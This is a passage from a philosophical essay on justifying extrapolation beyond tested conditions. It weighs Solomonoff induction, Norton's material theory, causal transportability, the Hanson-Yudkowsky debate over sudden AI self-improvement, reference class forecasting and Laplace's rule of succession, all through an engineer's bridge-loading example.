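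Suppose only two programs fit the engineer's readings. One has 10 bits and makes sag proportional to load. The other has 15 bits because it also includes an instruction to triple the slope beyond 10 tonnes. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/32,768, a ratio of 32 to 1. (Real programs would be longer, but only the difference in length affects the ratio.) For a 20-tonne lorry, the first program predicts a sag of 20 mm and the second 40 mm, so the method gives 20 mm a probability of 32/33, or 97%, and 40 mm a probability of 3%. The readings don't affect these odds, because they are equally probable under both programs.

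If the lorry crosses and the bridge sags by 40 mm, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one gets all the weight. Long programs can also together outweigh a short one if there are enough of them. If 32 different 15-bit programs all predicted 40 mm, their combined weight would equal that of the 10-bit program.

Solomonoff induction is attractive largely because it considers every pattern that a computer could generate, whereas Kemp and Tenenbaum's program could find only the forms on its list. Every pattern starts with some weight, so enough evidence can always raise it above the others. The programs that generate these patterns can also use random bits, so they can describe chance processes as well as fixed rules.

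### What the guarantee covers

The main mathematical result in the method's favor is about its total error, measured by log loss. A predictor that gave probability q to what happened has a loss of −log₂ q bits. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for a quarter, and zero for a correct prediction made with certainty.

Compare Solomonoff induction with a rival predictor whose own program is 15 bits long. That program is one of those in the sum, with a weight of 2^−15. The method therefore gives every possible string of data at least 2^−15 times the probability that the rival gives it. Taking logarithms,

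total loss of Solomonoff induction ≤ total loss of the rival + 15 bits.

The allowance stays at 15 bits however many predictions are made, so the average excess per prediction shrinks toward zero as the number of predictions grows. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that a bound of this kind holds for every string of data, with no assumption about what produced it. If a computable process produced the data, the predictions also converge, with probability 1, to that process's true probabilities.

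However, all 15 bits of extra loss may fall on a single prediction. If the bridge sags by 40 mm after the method gave that outcome a probability of 1/33, the loss is about 5 bits, well within the guarantee. The guarantee would even allow the method to give the true outcome a probability of 1 in 32,768 once. An extra 15 bits hardly matters over a million weather forecasts, but the one bad prediction may be the only one that matters to someone deciding whether to send a lorry over a bridge.

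The guarantee also depends on measuring error by log loss, which rewards a predictor for hedging. Many decisions don't allow hedging. The lorry, for example, either crosses or doesn't. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that if each prediction must be a plain 0 or 1, an opponent can construct a string on which the method gets every symbol wrong, even though either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time. They doubt that nature produces such strings, and they leave guarantees for other kinds of loss to future work.

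### Simple in which language?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of a string that begins with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, and one that prints ten zeros and then endless ones is longer. Someone who predicts from the shortest Python program will therefore expect another zero. But one could design an equally powerful language in which "ten zeros, then ones" is a basic instruction and endless zeros take more work to describe, and someone who uses that language will expect a one. Neth calls such languages "gruesome", after Goodman's "grue".

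Defenders of the method usually answer with the invariance theorem. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest program in language A that outputs the string x, a quantity known as the string's Kolmogorov complexity. For any two universal languages A and B, there is a fixed number c such that

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in A that can run any program written in B. Putting the interpreter in front of a B program makes an A program that is longer only by the length of the interpreter. That length is the same for every x, so it matters little when x is a string that takes a billion bits to describe. For related reasons, Solomonoff predictors that use different languages converge on the same predictions, with probability 1, as the data accumulate.

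When data are few, c can decide the answer. A c of 5 bits is enough to reverse the engineer's prediction. If the straight line takes 10 bits in language A and 15 in language B, and its rival takes 15 in A and 10 in B, switching from A to B changes the odds from 32 to 1 in favor of the straight line to 32 to 1 against it. The probability of a 40 mm sag rises from 3% to 97%. Ten readings that were each twice as probable under the straight line as under its rival would restore the original odds, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, or 32 × 32. Readings at loads of up to 10 tonnes would not restore them, however many the engineer took.

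Sterkenburg adds that c is fixed only once we choose both languages. Someone free to choose the languages can make the difference in complexity for a particular string as large as she likes. Hutter himself proved a similar result with Jan Leike in 2015. With a suitable universal computer, Solomonoff's method can start from practically any probability distribution over strings of a given length.

### Accessibility instead of simplicity

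Ebtekar and colleagues, including Hutter, accept this objection to absolute simplicity. They note that one can rewrite any set of probabilities as a preference for short descriptions in some language, so "simple" can mean whatever a person already preferred. In their 2026 reply, they replace simplicity with accessibility, or how easily the reasoner can reach a method of prediction from the information she already has.

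This idea comes from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who defends meta-induction. A meta-inductivist looks at how well the available methods of prediction have done so far and relies more on the successful ones. She can prove that in the long run she will do nearly as well as the best of those methods, even though she cannot prove that any of them will do well. The comparison includes only methods she could use. A predictor that contained next year's sports results would beat her, but she cannot obtain it, so losing to it is no reason to change her method.

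Ebtekar and colleagues measure accessibility by the length of the shortest pointer to a piece of information. In their example, one can convey *Hamlet* by writing out the full text, sending a compressed file, giving a command that downloads it, or, to somebody who knows the play, saying "Text of Hamlet". How short the pointer can be depends on what the recipient already has. They call everything a reasoner already has her "information vantage point" and represent it as a store of data that a universal computer can consult. A program is then short if it can fetch most of what it needs from the store.

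In the example of the 19 numbers, a short program can pick out the rule f₁(x) = x given only the observation that 4 turns into 4. No accessible program would pick out the rival f₂ until it had all three observations, because a program that did so earlier would have to contain information equivalent to those observations.

They prove a new guarantee that the method's total log loss exceeds a rival's by no more than the information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in the reasoner's store, up to a constant that depends on the reference computer. They also prove that no short procedure can be expected to create such information, even with random numbers. A rival can therefore do much better only if it started with information about the data that the reasoner lacked.

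I think this answers the language objection better than the invariance theorem does. The engineer no longer has to show that one language is right for everybody. If she has Python and a handbook on steel, a program that looks up a number in the handbook is short for her. A relation in which steel yields under heavy loads may then take only a few more bits to describe than the straight line, although its description would be long for someone who had never heard of yielding.

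But the new guarantee, as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge, is only that no realistic alternative will do substantially better than the method, not that the method will predict accurately. People who grew up with "grue" have information that makes "grue" the accessible word. The theorem applies to them as much as to us, and the extra loss it allows is enough for either group to be wrong about the next emerald. The theorem also still needs a reference computer. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest one that everybody could agree on, perhaps based on physics, and argue that the exact choice then matters little because the constants would be small. That is plausible for total loss over a long series, but a constant of 5 bits was enough to reverse the prediction for the lorry.

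Even with the computer fixed, the reasoner must choose how to use her past observations, and her choice affects how much she allows for surprises. She can treat them as the beginning of the string she is predicting. Her probability of a one after n zeros in a row then falls toward zero as n grows. Or she can put them in her store and start a fresh string, in which case the probability of a one never falls below some fixed positive level, however many zeros she has seen. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that the first version minimizes total loss over her life, while the second limits the loss in each new episode separately but gives a looser limit on the total. Someone facing a single dangerous test might well want the second version, but she can't determine from her observations which to use.

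Sterkenburg, writing a few months before this reply, questioned whether simplicity contributes anything. The convergence results require only that every candidate start with some positive weight, so many other weightings would also work. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the mathematics proves that the world is simple. It weakens the argument from accessibility less, because a candidate's starting weight determines the size of the allowance. Giving more weight to accessible predictors keeps the allowance small for the rivals a reasoner might actually use. This reasoning supports one particular inductive bias, as Sterkenburg would probably point out.

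### A method nobody can run

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because sorting the programs requires knowing whether a program that has produced nothing so far will ever produce the next symbol. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can answer such questions.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every predictor a computer can run, and therefore every predictor people can use, fails to learn some computable pattern. Given any such predictor, a computer can generate a string on which the predictor never does better than a coin toss. At each step, the computer works out the predictor's prediction and makes the next symbol one to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less.

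Solomonoff thought his method could still serve as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an approximation that runs all programs side by side, with the programs that begin with any given n bits together getting 2^−n of the computing time. It can compete with any method whose program is both fast and short, but the extra time it needs grows exponentially with the length of that program. If each bit doubles the time, competing with a 10-bit program takes about a thousand times as long as running it, and competing with a 100-bit program takes about 10³⁰ times as long.

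Neth argues that the defenders' two answers undermine each other. They answer the language objection by saying that all versions of the method converge, and the objection that nobody can run it by recommending approximations. But the proof of convergence requires each version to give some probability to everything that has some probability under the others. Putnam's argument implies that every computable approximation gives zero probability to some computable string, and two approximations can exclude different strings. Their predictions may then differ forever. A theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart implies that one of the two must even give some probability to shared evidence driving them toward complete disagreement. One could require all approximations to exclude the same strings, but that would be the kind of substantive assumption about the world that the method was meant to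 avoid.

The advice to approximate the ideal is also too vague to follow. Sterkenburg points out that any method a computer can run counts as an approximation, given a suitable universal computer and limit on computing time. He makes a similar criticism of a finding about neural networks. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), Mingard and colleagues set a network's adjustable numbers at random and found that it tended to compute simple functions, as measured by a standard compression algorithm. That may help explain why such networks predict new data well. In Sterkenburg's view, though, this is one particular bias that suits certain data, and calling it an approximation of a universal bias adds nothing. Processes also differ in how strongly they favor simple results. According to *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability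 applications* (2022), some simple patterns are improbable in systems less powerful than a universal computer, which weakens, but does not remove, the case for preferring simple hypotheses about the physical world.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

In *Embedded World-Models* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe a problem for a reasoner who is part of the world she is trying to model. Faster computers would not solve it, because an exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the reasoner, which would be as large as she is and leave no room in her for a model of the rest.

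Bayesian theory usually avoids this difficulty by assuming realizability, meaning that the prior gives the true process nonzero probability. A reasoner with low-fidelity models violates this assumption on purpose. None of the engineer's one-line formulas is exactly true of the bridge, so her set of models is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the true process.

The guarantee on total log loss still holds, because it only compares predictors with each other, but Demski and Garrabrant list five things that can go wrong. The reasoner's probabilities may swing back and forth forever, and they may not match how often events happen. She may also get averages, hidden quantities, and the causal relations between variables badly wrong.

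A coin illustrates the first two. Suppose a reasoner considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads one time in three or two times in three, and starts with even odds. Each head doubles the odds in favor of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them, so the odds depend only on how far heads are ahead. In a long run of tosses, that lead keeps growing, disappearing and changing sides. When heads are ten ahead, she is 99.9% sure of the second hypothesis and gives the next head a probability of about two thirds. Later, when tails are ten ahead, she is just as sure of the first. Both hypotheses are false, and more tosses never settle her opinion. Throughout, her total loss stays within one bit of the better hypothesis's loss, as guaranteed.

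Hidden quantities and causes matter more for the lorry. The load at which the girders begin to yield stays hidden until someone reaches it, and a model can predict sags at light loads very well while getting that number wrong. Decisions are affected too. Hutter defined a theoretical agent called AIXI by combining Solomonoff induction with a rule for choosing actions. Demski and Garrabrant note that the existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability, even though its guarantee on prediction does not.

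They also point out that a reasoner could be much smaller than the world and still have the right hypothesis, if she knew the true laws of physics and the starting conditions, but she would be unable to work out most of the consequences. Standard Bayesian theory doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that people know everything their beliefs imply. Solomonoff's weights don't allow for it either, because they depend on a program's length and ignore its running time. The laws that govern the atoms in a steel girder may be short to write down, but no engineer could use them to calculate the movement of every atom under a 20-tonne lorry. An engineer would use a much coarser formula from a handbook, and would need a reason to think that the formula still holds at that load.

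## The case for assuming that tested mechanisms carry over

The engineer may find that reason in what metallurgists know about steel. They have stretched samples to breaking point, and handbooks list the stress (force per unit area) at which each common grade begins to yield. Below that stress, steel stretches in proportion to the force on it and springs back afterwards. She therefore has grounds for drawing a straight line, and she also knows where it should end, which she could not have learned from her readings or from a general preference for simple rules.

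Norton (2003) argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* that all good inferences from experience depend on particular facts like these, and that there is no universal rule for making such inferences.

### Bismuth and wax

Norton compares two inferences that have exactly the same form: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. Chemists confidently accept the inference about bismuth after measuring a few samples, but the inference about wax is weak.

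Norton's explanation is that bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties. The word "generally" is needed because some elements, such as sulfur, come in several forms with different melting points. "Wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which lack this uniformity. Norton calls the fact that justifies an inference its material postulate. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* describes such facts as defeasible licenses, meaning that they give us a reason to believe a sample is representative, but further information can defeat that reason.

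Norton concludes that "all induction is local." He argues that restricting a universal rule to uniform classes of things does not rescue it, because nobody can say what "uniform" means without mentioning facts about bismuth and wax. The only alternative is to define it as "whatever the rule works for", which is circular. He makes a similar point about philosophers who prefer "green" to "grue" because "green" names a natural kind. Scientists use their current theories to find out which kinds are natural. He also rejects principles about the whole world. "Nature is uniform" is too vague to use. Bertrand Russell offered more specific principles, one of which denied that things can act on each other at a distance. If all learning from experience required that principle, nobody could learn anything in a universe where such action occurs.

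In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2025) treats simplicity in the same way, arguing that scientists who choose "the simplest curve" are relying on background facts that would be tedious to spell out. A physicist relating the pressure of a gas to its density starts with a straight line because she already expects the two to be roughly proportional. Someone studying ocean tides starts with sines and cosines because tides are cyclic, even though a sine written as a polynomial has infinitely many terms.

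A practical advantage of this view is that the engineer can investigate a fact. If she relied on a general rule, she would have to judge how reliable the rule is across all its uses, which is much harder. In the best case, the background facts and the evidence together leave only one possible answer. Newton's work on gravity is Norton's example. Suppose the Sun's pull on a planet is proportional to 1/rⁿ, where r is the distance between them. For a nearly circular orbit, the angle the planet travels from one closest approach to the next is

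360° / √(3 − n).

If n is 2, the angle is exactly 360° and the orbit stays in place. If n were 2.1, the angle would be about 379.5°, so the point of closest approach would move forward by 19.5° on every orbit. Astronomers observed that the orbits stayed almost fixed, so n had to be 2. Norton points out that Newton had already taken the risk of error when he accepted the theory that makes this calculation possible.

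### Does this only push Hume's problem back?

The objection that Sterkenburg and Grünwald raised against local assumptions also applies to Norton's facts. We learned from experience that samples of an element are alike, so some other fact must justify that inference, and so on. Norton seems only to have moved Hume's problem from the original inference to the facts that support it.

Norton accepts that there is a regress but considers it harmless, because tracing facts back to other facts only means giving the ordinary reasons scientists have for what they believe. Defending a universal rule by its past successes, by contrast, requires another rule to generalize from those successes, then another to defend that one, and so on without end, and nobody actually makes these inferences. In 2003 Norton left open where the chains of facts end. He thought they might stop at plain facts of experience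 and allowed that some might be circular. He now holds that the circles in a mature science are benign, and he compares two sets of claims that support each other to the two sides of an arch. He considers the traditional problem dissolved because his theory has no universal rules to justify.

I don't think the arch is enough, because false beliefs can support each other too. Norton's history of chemistry shows how long an unsupported belief can last. Aristotle assumed that matter inherits its properties from its elements, and he derived four elements (earth, air, fire and water) from the pairs hot and cold, moist and dry. Paracelsus still reasoned this way in the sixteenth century. Norton says the assumption carried an "inductive debt", meaning that it needed independent support, which nobody had supplied. Chemists eventually replaced it with the assumption that elements survive chemical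 changes unaltered, for which they did find support.

In his second book on the theory, Norton requires that the facts behind an inference be true. Aristotle's followers therefore had no justification for their list of elements, but they could not have known this from their confidence or from how well their beliefs fitted together. Norton also holds that a fact can justify an inference even if the person making the inference doesn't know it. This may be a good account of what makes an extrapolation sound, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide whether to send a lorry over a bridge and has only her beliefs about the facts.

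*The Facts of the Matter*, a reply to Norton's 2003 paper, raises a different objection, that the main disputes about induction concern its proper standards and aims and that material facts don't settle them. An example might be an engineer's choice between keeping total error low over a lifetime and limiting the error in a single dangerous test, which facts about steel can't settle.

But the regress need not worry her much if metallurgists have tested the relevant fact under the conditions she cares about. People may have tested all the parts of a case even if no one has tested the whole. Her bridge has never carried 20 tonnes, but samples of the same steel may well have borne the stress that 20 tonnes would cause.

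Reasoning from parts can yield predictions far beyond what anyone has observed. Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, notes that astronomers predict our Sun will die billions of years from now, though no human has watched it happen. Physicists also derived black holes from general relativity before anyone had observed one. Habaraduwa credits such successes to explanations that are "hard to vary", a phrase from the physicist David Deutsch. Someone who explains the seasons by a quarrel among the gods can swap one god for another and explain them just as well. An explanation with precise parts does not allow such swaps, so contrary evidence damages it more. These examples are all successes, so they don't show how often a precise explanation fails outside its tested domain.

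### Carrying a result to a new population

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out when researchers can carry a causal result from one population or set of conditions to another, a property they call transportability. They published the first results in 2011. In a simple case, researchers have run a trial in one town and want to know how well the treatment would work in another, where people's ages are different. The formula is

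P\*(recovery | do(treatment)) = the sum over all age groups z of P(recovery | do(treatment), z) × P\*(z).

P stands for probabilities in the town with the trial and P\* for probabilities in the new town. do(treatment) means that researchers give people the treatment, as in a randomized trial, instead of observing who takes it.

Suppose the treatment succeeds in 90% of young people and 30% of old people. In a town where 80% of people are young, the overall success rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%. In a town where only 20% are young, it is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30%, or 42%. The researchers can predict the 42% without treating anyone in the second town, because they only need to know what share of its people are young.

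They carry over the success rate for each age group. Pearl and Bareinboim show when this is legitimate using a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The researchers add a marker pointing to each variable whose causes may work differently in the new town. The formula is valid if, among treated people of a given age, the markers provide no further information about who recovers. Here a marker points to age and none points to recovery. Leaving out a marker for recovery is a structural assumption that the trial data cannot test. If old people in the new town take another medicine that cancels part of the treatment's effect, the prediction of 42% will be too high, however carefully the researchers ran the trial.

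The choice of diagram can change the answer even when the numbers stay the same. Suppose the researchers recorded whether people spoke the national language fluently, but not their ages. In the trial town, the fluent speakers were exactly the young people, who made up 80% of the population. The results therefore show 90% success among fluent speakers and 30% among everyone else. In the new town, only 20% of people are fluent. If that is because its people are older, the right prediction is 42%. If its people are the same ages as in the trial town but its schools teach the language badly, the right prediction is 78%, because fluency itself has no effect on recovery.

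Pearl and Bareinboim also showed that a mechanical procedure can find a valid formula whenever the diagram permits one. When the diagram permits no such formula, two models can match the diagram and all the available data but give different predictions for the new population.

None of this tells us the success rate for an age group that nobody has studied. Suppose a third town is 60% young adults, 20% old people and 20% children, and the trial included no children. The young adults contribute 54 percentage points to the overall success rate and the old people contribute 6. The children could add anything from 0 to 20, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. The researchers could assume that children respond as young adults do, which would give 78%, but their reason for assuming this would have to come from biology rather than the trial.

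A 20-tonne load in the engineer's bridge readings is like the children. If she describes the load by the stress it puts on the steel, it may be more like a familiar age group in a new town. How far she has to extrapolate depends partly on how she describes the load, and she needs a theory of bridges to choose the description.

### Which abstractions to trust

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about which description to use for AI that did not yet exist. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts and comments on whether a single AI system might suddenly improve itself until it was overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of this happening with a system that people had programmed directly at less than 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

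Hanson relied mostly on abstractions from the study of economic growth. Yudkowsky used "abstraction" to mean a boundary around things we group together to predict them. Hanson grouped the arrivals of animal brains, humans, farming and industry because a faster kind of growth began with each. He inferred that after the next such change, the economy might take between a week and a month to double in size.

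Yudkowsky objected that these events had very different causes. His *Whence Your Abstractions?* gives two ways to predict that hemlock will kill Socrates. One is to note that Socrates is human and that other humans have died after drinking it. The other is to study his biochemistry and work out that a substance in hemlock will stop his nerves from controlling his muscles. Someone could do this without ever having seen a poisoning.

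Yudkowsky was especially wary of extending a trend past a change in its causes. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, was the work of human engineers. He expected progress to speed up if minds running a million times faster took over that work, but he would not say by how much. He thought exact calculation was suitable for problems like the first moon rocket, whose parts are individually predictable, and that frequencies from similar cases work better for familiar kinds of projects. When something is new and its causes have changed, he recommended reasoning about the causes but drawing only loose conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favor one side.

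Hanson answered in a post called "Test Near, Apply Far" that new theories and abstractions are far too easy to invent, so people should first show that theirs are useful where much is already known. A physicist who proposes a new kind of matter to explain the voids in distant space should look for some nearby, or try to make it. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. He repeated the demand in *Vet Abstractions*, where he called the use of unvetted abstractions his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

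Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only abstractions tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it reasonably well.

Yudkowsky also argued that several abstractions can pass the same test. The history of Moore's law is consistent with computing power growing with time, with investment, or with the amount of thinking that engineers do. These abstractions imply different futures if engineers start to think much faster. He also criticized a theory of economic growth in which people create new ideas by combining old ones, for example three at a time. There are 161,700 such combinations of 100 old ideas, but the theory uses only the conclusion that there are more possible ideas than people to explore them. Growth figures can therefore support that conclusion, but they provide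 no evidence about how people come up with ideas.

Hanson replied that hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking the abstractions of growth economics against data and against each other. Yudkowsky had argued that natural selection did not face diminishing returns when it produced human intelligence, partly because a human brain is only four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Hanson also said this evidence was far from sufficient. Yudkowsky pointed out that Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers left out the possibility that the machines would think faster than people, and asked how many new assumptions could be added to a standard model before it counted as unvetted.

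I think Hanson's demand is a good way to eliminate bad mechanisms, since a mechanism that fails on familiar cases deserves little trust on remote ones. But it doesn't help us choose between mechanisms that pass, which was also a problem for his own abstractions.

Yudkowsky still wanted people to test their theories, and in a later essay he complained that they treat having a theory and looking at the evidence as alternatives. He described a startup founder who wanted to show users an early version of a product to see if they liked it. Yudkowsky predicted that they would not, because it was not the best tool for anything they were trying to do. He thought the founder learned little when they rejected it, because the founder had no model of the users to test. He asked people to state their predictions before an experiment and to drop the theory if it failed. He admitted that many people can't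 bring themselves to drop a theory and may be better off just collecting observations. He also warned that his stories were biased illustrations, so they don't show how often causal models succeed.

### The part that nobody checked

A mechanism can leave out something important even when every part that anyone has checked is correct. Suppose the engineer's handbook lists a yield stress of 250 megapascals for her steel. She calculates that every tonne on the bridge adds 12 megapascals to the stress in the most heavily loaded girder. The 20-tonne lorry would therefore add 240, so she expects the girder to hold. Metallurgists have tested the steel, and her readings agree with her calculation at every load up to 10 tonnes.

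However, she has forgotten the bridge's own weight, which puts 70 megapascals on the same girder before any traffic. The total under the lorry is 310 megapascals, and the steel begins to yield at 15 tonnes, because 70 + 15 × 12 = 250. She set her gauge to zero when the bridge was empty, so the readings never included the bridge's weight. At 10 tonnes the true stress was 190 megapascals, so the sag was still proportional to the load and nothing looked wrong.

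A trained engineer would not make this mistake, because engineers learned long ago to include a structure's own weight. People working with a new technology lack such experience. For example, the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, failed to allow for a reaction in the bomb's fuel.

Long success does not rule out an omission either. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers used Newton's theory to calculate where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Norton cites this as an inference that was strong because Newton's theory supported it. Urbain Le Verrier, who had made one of the calculations, later found that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than the theory allowed. He again proposed unseen matter, this time near the Sun, and astronomers spent decades looking for a planet they called Vulcan, which does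 not exist. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the extra turning, about 43 arcseconds per century, with general relativity, his new theory of gravity. Norton could rightly say that the second inference relied on a false claim, but Le Verrier had the same theory and the same kind of evidence both times.

Anyone who predicts from a mechanism also assumes that nothing outside it will make a difference. In Pearl and Bareinboim's diagrams, missing arrows and markers represent this assumption. The engineer can learn how the steel behaves by testing it, but those tests give her no reason to think that she has listed everything else that matters.

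The mechanism still gives her more to check than a straight line with no mechanism behind it, which would have led to the same wrong prediction. Because she is thinking about stress, she can ask what else stresses the girder, or measure the total stress directly, which would reveal the mistake while the bridge is empty. Measurements within her tested domain can't reveal every omission, such as a flawed weld that opens only above 15 tonnes and leaves no sign below that load. To judge how likely such a surprise is, she could look up how often other bridges have failed under loads that their engineers had calculated to be safe.

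## The case for relying on the record of similar cases

An engineer who looks up what happened to other bridges can allow for mistakes she doesn't know she has made. Suppose engineers have calculated 500 times that an old bridge would bear a load heavier than any it had carried, and four of those bridges failed. One may have had a bad weld, and the engineer for another may have forgotten to include the bridge's own weight. She doesn't need to know the causes to learn that such calculations go wrong about once in 125 times. She couldn't get that figure from her own calculation, which puts the stress below the yield point.

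People who favor this approach share Hanson's worry that new theories are too easy to invent. Hume advised against reasoning that would "connect too long a chain of consequences together", since something is sure to happen that upsets the reasoning. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole story has about a 35% chance of coming true, even though each added detail can make it sound more convincing.

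### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that decision-makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. People who take the inside view predict from the plan for the case at hand and a scenario of how it will unfold, while those who take the outside view start from what happened in similar cases. Kahneman and Lovallo blame the inside view for overly optimistic forecasts. Treating each choice in isolation can also make people too cautious, because they overlook how much the risks average out across many decisions.

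The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once made the optimistic mistake himself. In the 1970s he belonged to a team designing a high-school course. After a year's work, the members' estimates of the time remaining ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years.

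Psychologists have also found this pattern in controlled studies. In 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published a study of 37 students finishing their theses. On average, the students expected to need 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible, but they took 55.

Planners have turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's outcome from the actual performance of comparable projects. The American Planning Association recommended in 2005 that planners use it alongside their traditional methods, according to *From Nobel Prize to project management*. *The outside view*, a guide to corporate decisions, advises forecasters who think a case has unique features to start from the figure for the class and adjust it cautiously. The guide also cites a 2012 study of private equity investments in which the outside view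 worked better than a few analogies familiar to the decision-maker.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock reached similar conclusions from forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. His best forecasters usually began with a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in some wider class. To judge whether a particular family owns a pet, for example, they would first find out what share of households have one, then consider the family itself. Less than an hour of training, which included advice to look for comparison classes, improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. The training also covered other techniques, so the improvement can't be attributed to base rates alone. Most of the questions were about politics and economics over the following year or so, and forecasters could find plenty of precedents for them.

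### Counting trouble-free trials

A record with no failures in it is harder to use. The observed frequency is zero, but few people would conclude from three safe crossings that a bridge can't fall. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a formula for such cases in the eighteenth century. If something has happened on all of n trials, the rule of succession gives its probability of happening on the next one as

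(n + 1) / (n + 2).

Laplace assumed that the event has the same unknown probability on every trial, and that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the first trial. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, recounts that Laplace applied the formula to 5,000 years of sunrises and put the odds of another sunrise at 1,826,214 to 1. Many people have ridiculed him for this, although he added that anyone who understood what makes the sun rise should be far more confident.

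Thomas Bayes had earlier used the same starting assumption, but his friend Richard Price reported that Bayes came to doubt whether everyone would find it reasonable.

The oatmeal example shows how much the prediction depends on the assumption. Giving equal weight to all eight histories of three breakfasts made it impossible to learn anything from earlier breakfasts. Laplace in effect gives equal weight to each possible number of tasty breakfasts, so zero, one, two and three get a quarter each. Only one history has three tasty breakfasts, so it gets the whole quarter. Three histories have two, so each of those gets a twelfth. After two tasty breakfasts in a row, the history in which the third is also tasty has a weight of 1/4 and the one in which it isn't has a weight of 1/12, so the odds are 3 to 1 that the third will be tasty.

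The rule extends to longer periods. Zabell shows that after n successes in a row, the probability that a whole series of N trials will turn out to contain only successes is (n + 1)/(N + 1). If m trials are still to come, N is n + m, so the probability of at least one failure among them is

1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = m / (n + m + 1).

After the space shuttle's first 24 flights, for example, the rule gave a probability of 1/26, or about 4%, of losing the next one.

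Flights are easy to count, but many records cover a stretch of time with no natural unit. Here is the chance of at least one failure in the next year, after trouble-free periods of different lengths, if we treat each year, month or day as one trial.

| Trouble-free record | Counting years | Counting months | Counting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 3.1% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 10 years | 8.3% | 9.0% | 9.1% |
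| 1 year | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| None | 50% | 92% | 99.7% |

The choice of unit is a structural assumption. It hardly affects the answer after thirty years without an event, but it determines the answer when there is no record at all, and no fact about the world settles which unit to use.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, use an example of two seismologists to explain why the forecast changes with the number of trials the record is divided into. Both have watched a region for a decade without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives the next decade a 33% chance of an earthquake. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 48%. They disagree because they started from different priors. Before either had looked at the record, the first seismologist's method gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, and the second's gave it 1/11.

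Sevilla and Erdil remove the dependence on units by treating time as continuous. After a period T without an event, their formula gives the probability of at least one event in a further period t as

t / (T + t).

This gives 3.2% for the year after thirty years without an event, whatever the unit of time. But the probability approaches 100% as T shrinks toward zero, so the correction makes predictions worse when there is no record. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is a poor guide when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait before the event. The choice of rule matters less once several events are on record. For the chance of another very large earthquake in Chile before 2030, Laplace's rule gives 76% and theirs gives 62% when they use the latest three earthquakes, but about 60% and 56% when they use fourteen.

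All these formulas also assume that the next trial is of the same kind as the earlier ones. If nothing heavier than 10 tonnes has crossed the bridge in thirty years, the 3% applies to another year of such traffic, not to a year that includes the 20-tonne lorry. For that year, the engineer needs a record of other bridges under loads they had not carried before, and she has to decide which bridges to include.

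### Which cases are similar?

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to supply a frequency for a new one. The reference class problem is that every case belongs to many such classes, and their frequencies often differ.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Narrowing the class makes its members more like the new case but leaves fewer of them. After r failures in n trials, Laplace's rule estimates the chance of failure as (r + 1)/(n + 2). For the 500 bridges in the engineer's record, four of which failed, that is about 1%. If only three of those bridges share her bridge's design and age, and none of the three failed, the rule gives 1/5, or 20%. That figure comes mainly from the imaginary failure the rule adds to every record. Reichenbach's advice doesn't specify how many cases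 make the statistics reliable, or what to do when two equally narrow classes have only her bridge in common.

Alan Hájek, another philosopher, argued in 2007 that the problem affects the other main accounts of probability as well as the one that defines it as a frequency. On his view, a probability is always relative to some condition, and a question about the probability of a single case is incomplete unless it specifies one.

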